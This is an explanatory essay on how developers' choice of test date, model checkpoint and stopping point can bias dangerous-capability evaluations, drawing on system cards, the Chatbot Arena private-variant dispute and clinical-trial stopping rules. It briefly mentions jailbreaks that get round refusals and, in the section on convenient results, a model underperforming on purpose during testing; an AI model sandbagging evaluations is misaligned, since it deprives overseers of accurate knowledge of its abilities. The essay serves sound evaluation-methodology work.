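# Timing, stopping and checkpoint choice in frontier AI evaluation reports

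## How dangerous-capability tests are run and reported

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, for instance by guiding someone through making a biological weapon or by breaking into computer systems unaided. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tests during a model's training and before its release. They publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards that usually appears on release day. Outsiders learn much of what they know about a new model's dangers from this report. The company that wrote it usually also decided when to test, which version of the model to test and when to stop testing.

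Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by an industry body of AI developers, sorts the exercises into three types, which differ considerably in time and expense. A relative assessment compares the new model's scores on automated question sets ("benchmarks") with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe, and takes days. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model has a particular skill, such as laboratory technique, that attackers now lack and would need to cause serious harm. It takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. In a threat simulation, people act out a large part of an attack using harmless substitutes, some with the model and some without, so that testers can measure how much the model helps. These simulations are too expensive for developers to run for every model.

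The Virology Capabilities Test, an example of a bottleneck test in biology, poses questions about virology, many of them with images. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that human experts average 0.221 on the test and that the model scored 0.58. Answering questions about viruses is not the same as growing one, and Anthropic also considered the model's results on longer tasks and the judgment of specialists who tried to plan attacks with its help. Anthropic concluded only that the model may have crossed the relevant threshold.

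OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a cyberattack test called ExploitBench, in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. In a further test run by experts, Astra broke into a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system.

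The third area, automated AI research, is included because a model that could do AI researchers' work might make all the other dangers arrive sooner. METR, a non-profit evaluator, wrote RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that compares models with human experts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, recorded in November 2025 that Google DeepMind ran five of the tasks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and left out two because of security concerns about internet access. Such tests are no longer enough on their own to assess this capability. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also asked whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's own progress and whether the model could substitute for its senior researchers, and answered no to both.

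### What a threshold commits a developer to

Test scores matter because developers have promised to add safeguards or hold a model back if it reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each area, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a person with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. A model at High in biology or cyber needs strong protections against misuse before release. A model at Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI has committed to halting further development until it has specified adequate ones.

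OpenAI acted on the promise with Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in the unreleased model. By 1 September, it had decided that Astra met the threshold and had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections. It released Astra on 3 September.

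Other thresholds commit the developer to less. Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI policy research centre. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists, for each threshold, what the company plans to do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic does not commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures on its own. It still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

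Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a company document written to meet legal requirements, OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by judging all the evidence together, so no score settles the decision automatically. On some tests, a low score can be nearly enough to rule out that the model has reached the threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has and often leads to more testing.

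### Checkpoints and helpful-only versions

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, in a very large number of small steps, and the developer saves copies along the way. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint, though Anthropic uses the word "snapshot". During the first phase, pretraining, the model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. During the second, post-training, the developer shapes it into an assistant that follows instructions, uses tools, works through long problems and refuses harmful requests. The checkpoint the developer intends to release is called the release candidate.

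Training after a checkpoint can change almost any test result, because the model may get better at long tasks, learn to use a tool it used to handle badly, or start refusing questions it used to answer. A score therefore describes only the checkpoint tested, and applying it to a later one requires an argument. The Frontier Model Forum considers it good practice to test a model identical or very similar to the one released. Some developers are trying out a method in which they test a nearby checkpoint and then use automated measurements to confirm that little has changed since, but the Forum says these techniques "are not yet reliable". Anthropic generally tests several checkpoints and bases its final decision on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

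When a model refuses to answer a question about pathogens, the tester does not learn whether it could have answered. An attacker may still be able to get the answer by using a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the refusals) or, with access to the weights, by retraining the model. Developers therefore also test a helpful-only version, one without the training that makes a model refuse.

The helpful-only version is separate from the model that ships and may come from a different point in training. For Mythos 5.1, the specialists generally worked with an earlier helpful-only checkpoint, which Anthropic considered representative, while the automated tests for help with novel weapons ran on the final model. The earlier checkpoint still refused occasionally. Testers may therefore have to choose between the checkpoint that ships, whose refusals can interfere with testing, and an older one that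 refuses much less often.

### Drawing out what a model can do

A model that is asked a hard question once, in plain words, may fail at something it can do. Elicitation means getting the model's best performance through better prompts, tools, more computing and repeated attempts. Much of this work goes into the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, a memory and the chance to take many steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that a harness that tracks progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler harness.

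The other large factor is the token budget, which caps how many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a model may use on a task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, raised the budget in a simulated network attack from 10 million tokens to 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget tested. OpenAI argues that in such cases a report should present the score as performance under that harness and budget, not as the limit of the model's ability.

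Elicitation has no natural end, because there is nearly always another prompt or a larger budget to try, and people outside the company will keep trying after release. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. The Frontier Model Forum proposes a practical limit, which is that testers should put in about as much effort as a realistic attacker would and leave some margin for techniques not yet invented. Someone must still decide how much effort a realistic attacker would make. A stopping rule would settle that before the scores come in, by stating in advance the conditions under which testing ends.

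### Ability tests and safeguard tests

The tests described so far measure what a model can do, while a safeguard test checks whether the protections around the model hold when somebody tries to get past them. These protections include the model's own trained refusals, automated filters that block dangerous exchanges, and monitoring of accounts. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards for the general public. An ability test run without the safeguards should give about the same result for both, but a safeguard test should give different results.

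A refusal counts as a success in a safeguard test, but in an ability test it keeps testers from measuring what the model can do. The two kinds of test can also use different settings. For its GPT-5.6 update of August 2026, OpenAI measured ability at the model's maximum reasoning effort, to get an upper bound, and safety behaviour at the lowest setting it offers, because most use happens there. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor. It was still able to write an attack, an ability that the refusal rate doesn't measure.

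A developer needs both kinds of result before it can decide on release, since strong safeguards may make a very capable model acceptable. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* provides for a separate safeguards report, which an internal group of company leaders reviews alongside the capabilities report. Readers can mistake one kind of result for the other, because a statement that a model "did not provide" dangerous help may mean that it lacked the knowledge or that it had the knowledge and declined. A third kind of test measures whether a model is inclined to deceive or to exceed its instructions, and is relevant here mainly where it affects the timing of the other two.

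### A schematic calendar

The table sets out the usual order of events, with the choices that the developer makes at each stage. No company follows it exactly.

| Stage | What usually happens | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| First usable checkpoint | Training continues; staff run quick automated tests on saved checkpoints | Date: how early testing starts and how often it recurs |
| Internal deployment | Employees begin to use a checkpoint in their own work, sometimes for AI research | Date: whether testing comes before or after this use begins |
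| Release candidate | The developer settles on a version to ship and runs longer tests, some on a helpful-only version | Checkpoint: which version supplies each score |
| External testing | Outside evaluators receive access for a limited time | Checkpoint: which version they get. Stopping point: how long they have |
| Threshold and release decisions | Elicitation ends; company leaders weigh the evidence | Stopping point: when the search for more ability is over |
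| Release and system card | The model goes out and the developer publishes its report | Publication: which results appear, and in what detail |

Stages overlap, and some are skipped. External evaluators may start before the developer has a release candidate, and Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers begin a limited deployment while in-house tests are still running, if early signs suggest low risk. A model deployed internally may never be released. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, describes a model in the company's August 2026 report that is somewhat more capable than its released contemporary, Mythos 5, and is for internal use only. A schedule that counts back from a launch does not cover such a model. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions an alignment evaluation, a test of the model's inclinations, that can block internal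 use, so at least one kind of test comes before the second row.

Developers choose what to publish after they know the results, and how much they disclose varies. In the biology and chemistry part of its 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai ran their final round of safety tests on the version they released. Meta reported that it had tested Llama 4 for help with weapons but did not disclose the method or scope, and the institute found no mention of such tests from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Developers can have good reasons to withhold information, since a detailed account of a successful attack plan is itself dangerous. Anthropic reserves the right to redact its periodic risk reports for public safety, legal reasons, privacy or the protection of trade secrets, and commits to disclosing that each redaction exists.

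### Which result is convenient

If testers find little dangerous capability, the developer can release the model on schedule with its existing safeguards. If they find a lot, it may have to delay, restrict access or build new protections, as OpenAI did with Astra. A low score is therefore usually more convenient for the developer, and the worry is that testers will stop looking too soon. A drug company running a trial has the opposite incentive. It hopes for a large effect, so the familiar worry is that it will keep measuring and re-analysing until it finds one.

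Developers usually want low scores on dangerous-capability tests, but there are exceptions. A high cyber score can impress customers, and a developer that already treats its models as over a threshold gains little from another low score. In safeguard tests, the developer hopes for a high rate of blocked attacks. Less effort tends to produce the more reassuring result in both kinds of test, because half-hearted elicitation makes a model look weak and a half-hearted attacker makes safeguards look strong.

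A team can unintentionally bias a result by checking unexpected scores more carefully than expected ones. Suppose a team expects a model to fall short of a threshold, and the first run comes out low. With the launch two weeks away, the team moves on to the next test. Had the score been high, the same people would have checked the scoring, looked for leaked answers and run the test again. Each step is reasonable, but errors that raise the score get caught more often than errors that lower it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers write down their questions, methods and scoring criteria before they begin. This practice, called pre-registration, can help prevent confirmation bias, "fishing" for particular results and changes to the criteria after the fact. The Forum also suggests that an unexpectedly low early score may call for closer testing, because the cause may be a faulty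 set-up or a model that is underperforming on purpose.

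## How the choice of date, checkpoint and stopping point moves a result

Every test score contains some luck. If testers decide which checkpoint to test and when to stop before they see any scores, luck is as likely to raise the result as to lower it. If they decide afterwards, they may favor scores that luck has pushed in one direction, even when they measured every score honestly. Two examples with invented numbers show how large the effect can be.

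### Illustration: five checkpoints of equal ability

Suppose a developer saves five checkpoints late in training, and each would score exactly 0.78 on a dangerous-capability test with unlimited questions. All five are truly below the threshold of 0.80. Because a real test has a limited number of questions, each measured score lands somewhat above or below 0.78. The typical size of this error, called the standard error, is 0.03 here, about what you would get with 190 right-or-wrong questions. Suppose also that the five errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

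A randomly chosen checkpoint's measured score crosses the threshold if random error raises it by at least 0.02, or 0.02 ÷ 0.03 = 0.67 standard errors. If the error is normally distributed, this happens about 25% of the time.

Now suppose the developer tests all five and reports the highest score. Each score has a 0.7475 probability of staying below 0.80, so all five stay below it with probability 0.7475⁵ = 0.233, and the highest score crosses the threshold about 77% of the time. The lowest score crosses only if all five do, which has a probability of 0.2525⁵ = 0.001, or about 0.1%.

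The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.163 standard errors above the mean. The expected highest score is therefore 0.78 + 1.163 × 0.03 = 0.815, and by symmetry the expected lowest is 0.745. Each additional checkpoint tested widens the expected gap, but by less than the one before.

| Checkpoints tested | Chance that the highest crosses 0.80 | Chance that the lowest crosses 0.80 | Expected highest | Expected lowest |
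|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| 2 | 44% | 6% | 0.797 | 0.763 |
| 5 | 77% | 0.1% | 0.815 | 0.745 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.0001% | 0.826 | 0.734 |

If the true score is 0.78, a developer who reports the lowest result happens to reach the right verdict. But if the true score is 0.82, just over the threshold, a single checkpoint looks safe 25% of the time and the lowest of five looks safe 77% of the time. The average of all five would look safe only about 7% of the time, because averaging shrinks the standard error to 0.013.

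Assuming independent errors somewhat overstates the usual effect. Testers tend to give every checkpoint the same questions, so an unusually easy set raises all five scores. If half of the error variance were common to all five, the expected highest score would be 0.805 and the expected lowest 0.755.

A developer can remove the luck by testing the selected checkpoint again on fresh questions. In the original example, its expected score returns to 0.78 because the luck that made it the highest or lowest does not repeat. If the checkpoints really differ in ability, the difference still appears in the second test.

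### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Choosing among versions of a model has caused a public dispute, though over a leaderboard on which developers want high scores. Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, shows users two anonymous answers to their prompt and asks them to vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a strength π for each AI model, such that model i beats model j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). The leaderboard shows these strengths on a different scale, where a model with a 100-point lead over another beats it about 64% of the time.

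Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that a few companies privately entered many unreleased variants and did not have to publish the scores of those they dropped. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before it released its Llama 4 models, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

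The statistical argument is the same as for the five checkpoints. If each variant's measured score contains some error, the expected best score is higher than the expected score of any one variant. To see how much this mattered, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The team also entered two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both strong candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

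Arena, the leaderboard's operator, replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so their scores do not differ meaningfully. That is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a company that is free to publish either score will publish 1069, and readers will see the model ranked four places higher than with the other score.

The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the gain. The paper's simulation leaves this unclear, because one passage reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and another reports about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and that this spread determines the size of the gain. Arena's own simulation, which started from real votes, put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The gain then shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

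The scores of the identical copies allow a rough check. If their margins of about 21 points either way are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 21 points too high, and more votes would reduce that excess towards Arena's figure. Luck alone therefore probably explains a gain of 10 to 20 points. A much larger gain has to come from real differences between the variants.

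Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, defends gains of that kind, arguing that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. This defence is reasonable if the developer then releases the winning variant. Similarly, a developer that uses a dangerous-capability test to find its least dangerous variant, and releases exactly that one, has done something useful. The result misleads only if the developer releases a different variant.

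Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced that an "experimental chat version" of the company's Maverick model had scored 1417 on the leaderboard, but the Maverick that people could download was a different version. In a statement that the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced, the leaderboard's organisers wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the downloadable version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that it ranked 32nd. The experimental version had ranked second.

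The gap of thirty places probably overstates the difference in quality, since neighbouring models on the leaderboard often have almost the same score. The experimental version also did well partly because it wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, and it fell to fifth place when the organisers adjusted for presentation. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

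Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's 27 private variants, so how much Meta gained from testing them remains unknown. Willison considered this secrecy the most important problem. Arena had defended its policy by pointing out that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison answered that companies could still enter dozens of models, keep the best and quietly withdraw the rest. Arena has since said that if a developer tests more than 10 variants in parallel, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until that model has collected 2,000 fresh votes. This addresses the advantage of picking a variant that scored well by luck, but readers still do not learn how the other variants scored. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score and limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time.

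This evidence shows that companies select among versions when a score matters to them and nobody requires them to publish the other scores. None of it is evidence that a developer has picked a low-scoring checkpoint for a dangerous-capability test. Selection in such tests can also err towards caution, as with Anthropic's rule of using the highest score among its snapshots.

### Illustration: a search that ends too soon

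With elicitation, the developer decides how long to keep raising a single score, rather than selecting among finished scores as it does with checkpoints. Suppose the best score testers have found after t days is 0.9(1 − e^(−0.05t)), which rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 0.9. The threshold is again 0.80.

| Day | Best score found so far | Gain over the previous week |
|---|---|---|
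| 7 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 14 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 28 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| 42 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 63 | 0.86 | 0.02 |

Setting the formula equal to 0.80 gives e^(−0.05t) = 1/9, so the score reaches the threshold at t = ln 9 ÷ 0.05, or about 44 days. If the search ends before then, the model will score below the threshold, although the testers could have reached it with more time.

A team that meets once a week and ends the search if the best score looks safe would stop on day 7, with a score of 0.27. If the same team tested a weaker model, whose score levels off at 0.6 and never reaches the threshold, the best score after a week would be 0.18 and the team would stop again. The verdict is the same for a model that can cross the threshold and one that cannot, so the team can infer almost nothing from it about which kind of model it tested.

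A team that commits to stopping on day 28 gets 0.68 for the stronger model and 0.45 for the weaker. It also misses the danger, because 28 days is too short to find it. But the team won't stop early because it likes a score, and its results can be compared with those for any other model tested the same way for 28 days. If the report also states that the stronger model's score rose by 0.09 in the last week, readers will not take 0.68 as its limit.

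The team could instead stop at a plateau, when another week of work adds less than a set amount to the score. If that amount is 0.02, the team stops on day 63 with 0.86 for the stronger model and on day 56 with 0.56 for the weaker, and both verdicts are right. If it is 0.05, the verdict on the stronger model is wrong, because the team stops on day 42, at 0.79, two days before the score would have crossed the threshold.

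Real searches are less smooth than this curve. A score may stay flat for two weeks and then jump when somebody gives the model a better tool, so a plateau may only mean that the testers have run out of ideas. Testers may also run out of budget before the score levels off, as in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, where performance was still rising at the largest token budget.

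Luck can also raise the best score. If testers try twenty equally good prompts, and each score has a standard error of 0.03, the highest score will on average be about 0.056 above that prompt's true level, for the same reason that the highest of five checkpoints scored above its own.

### Repeated looks at accumulating data

Medical statisticians studied a similar problem in clinical trials that compare two treatments. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the treatments are equally good. A single analysis at the end of the trial therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the researchers also analyse the data along the way, and stop as soon as they find a significant difference, the chance of a false positive rises above 5% because each analysis could produce one.

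Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and a colleague, Rowe, published calculations of the effect in 1969. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, describe how McPherson later put the result into a two-page note that doctors could follow. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the figures for tests at the 5% level when the treatments are in fact equal:

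| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |

With no limit on the number of looks, a false positive becomes certain. Five looks at one trial produce at least one false positive 14% of the time, compared with 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) for five separate trials. Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud (2017) explain in *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* that the rate is lower for one trial because each later analysis includes the patients from earlier ones, so the looks are not independent.

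Pocock uses a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma to illustrate the problem. At the third of five looks at the data, tumours had shrunk in 45% of patients on one combination and 47% on the other. By the fifth look the rates were 34% and 53%, a significant difference at the usual 5% level. Because there had been five looks, Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive". Researchers can allow for the extra looks by demanding stronger evidence at each one, provided they fix the number of looks in advance. For five looks, the required level is 1.6% instead of 5%. In Pocock's survey of cancer trials, 33 of 40 had analysed interim results, but 22 of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules had none.

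Elicitation resembles a trial in that people watch results arrive and can stop when they see one they like. In both, repeated attempts make a lucky result more likely. If a report gives only the final score, without the number of attempts or the reason for stopping, readers can't tell how much of the result came from the decision to stop.

The 14% figure does not apply to elicitation, because it assumes that the treatments are equal and that every positive finding is therefore false. During elicitation, a better prompt or tool may reveal an ability that the model had all along. If so, the score that crosses 0.80 on day 44 is a true finding, and it took 44 days because the ability was hard to bring out. If testers applied the trial statisticians' correction and demanded a higher score because they had made many attempts, they would discount real ability. A better check is to run the winning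 set-up again on new questions, since real ability will show up again and luck mostly will not. A model can gain a few points on a multiple-choice test by guessing, but it is very unlikely to write a working attack on a browser by chance, so a single success on that kind of task is already strong evidence.

A limit on the number of attempts would also suit a trial better than elicitation, because it guards against false discoveries but makes false reassurance more likely.

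Statisticians disagree about whether the stopping rule should affect how people interpret the data. Armitage (2013), interviewed in *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, discusses a 1963 review by his friend Frank Anscombe, who called sequential analysis "a hoax". Anscombe argued that a result depends on what researchers observed, not on what they would have done had they observed something else, so they may stop a trial whenever they like. Armitage was not convinced, partly because Anscombe's approach asks researchers to put vague prior beliefs into numbers.

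For elicitation, Anscombe's argument is most persuasive when the report includes every score and the day testers obtained it. Readers can then see that 0.27 on day 7 is an early point on a steep curve, whatever the team's reason for stopping. They can't see this if the report gives only the final score.

### How a result goes out of date

Later training and better methods can both make a score out of date, even one free of luck and selection. In the elicitation example, suppose a better harness a year later makes the search twice as fast, with the same checkpoint and the same 28 days. The score would be 0.85 instead of 0.68, and it would cross the threshold on day 22. The original testers made no mistake, but anyone still relying on their result would underestimate the checkpoint.

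Changes in scoring can have a similar effect within days. When Llama 4 came out, the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave the smaller model, Scout, 36 points on its index. The Decoder reports that Scout rose to 43 after Artificial Analysis began to accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A", while the larger model, Maverick, rose only from 49 to 50. The models had not changed, so Scout had apparently lost points for how it worded correct answers. Meta's head of generative AI blamed the uneven early results partly on companies that were still getting the models to run properly, which is another reason a launch-week score may be too low.

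A developer may also publish scores for a model it is still training. Meta did this with Llama 4 Behemoth, announcing that the model beat several competitors on science and mathematics tests. Because the finished model will probably score higher, an early score does little harm to a company that wants to look strong. But an early score on a dangerous-capability test probably understates what the model people eventually use will be able to do.

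A developer can affect the result by testing before a large round of training or before a new harness is ready. Testing early usually lowers the result, but not always, because later training can also weaken an ability.

### Direction of the bias

The table assumes that the reader wants to know what the released model can do with serious effort.

| Choice | Usual direction of the bias | What a reader must know to correct it |
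|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint: report the lowest of several scores | Down | How many checkpoints the developer tested, every score and the standard error |
| Checkpoint: report the highest of several scores | Up, if the differences are luck | The same, plus a second test of the selected checkpoint on fresh questions |
| Checkpoint: test a version other than the one released | Down if later training added ability; up if the developer tuned the tested version for the test | Which version produced each score and how it differs from the released one |
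| Stopping point: stop when the score looks safe | Down, often by a lot | The date and score of each round, and the reason for stopping |
| Stopping point: stop on a fixed day | Down if the score is still rising | The number of days and the gain in the last round |
| Stopping point: stop at a plateau | Slightly down; more if the definition is loose or the testers ran out of ideas | The definition of the plateau and what the testers tried |
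| Stopping point: keep the best of many attempts | Up through luck, which partly offsets ability not yet found | The number of attempts and a repeat of the best set-up on fresh questions |
| Date: test early in training or with older methods | Usually down | The test date, the harness and scoring method, and what has changed since |

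## The case for fixing the choices before testing starts

A developer that hopes for a low score may be able to get one by choosing the date, the checkpoint or the stopping point after seeing early results. The most direct remedy is to make those choices before the first test. The developer would write down what it will run, on which version of the model and for how long, and give a dated copy to someone outside the company. It would then follow the plan or explain each departure. A plan also guards against unintentional bias by holding a team to the amount of work it thought necessary before testing began, so the case for one doesn't depend on believing that developers cheat.

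The usual alternative is for the developer to choose freely and disclose afterwards what it did. Suppose two developers each report that they searched for a dangerous ability for 14 days and reached a score of 0.45. The first had planned to search for 14 days, while the second had planned 28 but stopped early because it liked the score. Both reports are accurate and may match word for word, even though the second developer did only half the work it had thought necessary. A reader can tell the two cases apart only if there is a plan dated before day 1.

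Publishing every daily score would help, but readers couldn't tell whether any test runs had been left out. They could check for missing runs if the developer also published a list of planned runs, made before anyone knew the scores. The list would also help an honest developer show that it always meant to stop on day 14, which is otherwise hard to show.

Fixing the choices before testing would also help outside evaluators. Companies give them access voluntarily, and Chan told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". He blamed the same problem for short testing windows. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude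 Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator that finds something odd on the fifth day has to ask for more time as a favour, unless the developer agreed to it before testing began.

### What clinical trials fix in advance

Medicine has the most developed rules of this kind. They cover registration, outcomes, early stopping, changes of plan and the publication of results.

Under *L. Clinical Trials*, the current policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), journals should consider publishing a trial only if the researchers entered it in a public registry by the time the first patient consented to take part. Without a registry, if a company ran six trials of a drug and published the two that went well, doctors would have no way of knowing about the other four. According to the ICMJE, registering a trial afterwards, for example when submitting the manuscript, meets none of the rule's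 purposes. The committee also rejects entries with uninformative answers in any of the 24 required fields, and entries that the registry keeps hidden in a "lock box".

US federal rules are looser, with a registration deadline of 21 days after the first participant enrols, according to Columbia University's *FinalRule NIH ICMJE Summary Table*. Three weeks of data reveal little in a trial that lasts for years, but a whole model evaluation can take less time than that. The deadline in model testing therefore has to be the first scored run, which is the counterpart of the first patient's consent.

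AI developers would find it hard to copy two features of trial registration: public plans and a penalty for not registering. A public plan for a bioweapons test might tell attackers which skills matter most, so a developer would have to file parts of it confidentially, perhaps with a government institute. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) refuses to accept a similar arrangement for trials, in which registered details are kept in a confidential "lock box". Medical journals can also refuse to publish an unregistered trial, but an AI developer publishes its own system card, so no editor can reject it.

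*E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), from the US drug regulator, the FDA, tells companies to write a protocol before the trial begins that sets out all the important details of the design and the main features of the analysis. The protocol should generally name a single primary variable, the measurement that will decide whether the drug worked. If the drug does nothing, a trial that measures twenty unrelated outcomes still has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one significant difference at the 5% level. A company that chooses its main outcome after the trial can choose that one.

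An AI developer usually runs many tests for each capability threshold and judges them together. If it hasn't said in advance which results will decide the judgment, it can later dismiss a high score as not very relevant. It also needs to decide beforehand how it will calculate each score. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that one developer counted a hacking challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded, while another allowed 12. If a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a challenge, it has a 79% chance of solving it within 30 attempts and a 46% chance within 12. Either number of attempts is defensible, provided the developer didn't choose it after seeing both results.

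### Rules for stopping early

Researchers often want to look at the data before a clinical trial ends, because it is wrong to keep giving patients the worse treatment once the answer is clear. They plan these looks in advance, and an independent committee often examines the data so that the sponsor doesn't see it. Repeated looks produce extra false positives, so Pocock required a stricter significance threshold, the same at every look. In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that is extremely strict at first and relaxes later. The table gives the thresholds under both methods for five equally spaced looks. Researchers stop the trial if equally good treatments would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one less often than the stated percentage of the time.

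| Look | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Both boundaries hold the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. Under O'Brien and Fleming's, researchers can stop at the first look only if the difference is overwhelming. In exchange, the significance threshold at the final look is 4.1%, not much stricter than the 5% that would apply without earlier looks.

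Trialists may also stop for futility, when the early data make it very unlikely that the trial will ever show a benefit. This leaves the drug company with nothing to sell. The equivalent in model testing is to end the search because the model seems unlikely to cross the threshold, which gives the developer the result it was hoping for. In model testing, the strict early boundary should therefore apply to stopping for futility rather than to stopping on a positive finding. Testers should be free to stop on day 2 if the model has already written a working attack, but its failure to write one by then should almost never be grounds for stopping. O'Brien and Fleming's percentages do not apply to model testing, but testers can still use a boundary that starts strict and relaxes as evidence accumulates.

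### Changes of plan and deadlines for results

Plans change for good reasons, and trial rules allow for that. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items that researchers should include when they report a randomised trial. It opens with a principle from the statistician Douglas Altman: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done." Researchers should give the registration date and say where to find the protocol and the statistical plan. They should report and explain any important change made after the trial began, including unplanned outcomes or analyses. They should also describe any interim analyses and stopping guidelines and, where relevant, explain why the trial ended or stopped.

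These items are useful largely because readers can compare the paper with the protocol. A developer without a dated plan can describe its changes only from memory, and nobody else can check the description. METR has done something close to what CONSORT requires for its time horizon measure, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. According to OpenAI, when METR expanded its set of tasks and switched testing software, it announced the change and re-evaluated models under the new set-up.

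Section 801 of the US Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA 801) requires the company or institution responsible for a covered trial to post the results, generally within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. The requirement includes unfavorable results and is meant to stop companies from withholding them, although compliance has been uneven. In model testing, a similar deadline would also cover models that developers use only internally if it ran from the end of testing rather than from release.

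### Who asks for what

Few authors ask for a fixed schedule as such. Most want fuller reports, and some want one particular choice settled in advance.

The most detailed proposal is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether a model can help with chemical or biological weapons. It cites CONSORT and the pre-registration of social science studies as precedents. A system card gets one point, half a point or none on each of 28 criteria. Developers must identify the versions they tested and state whether any was identical to the one released. If none was, full credit requires an estimate of the difference in capability. Developers must also describe their elicitation methods, and full credit requires reporting the limits on time or tokens. They must also state how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. McCaslin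 and colleagues regard a few hours or days as a sign of rushing.

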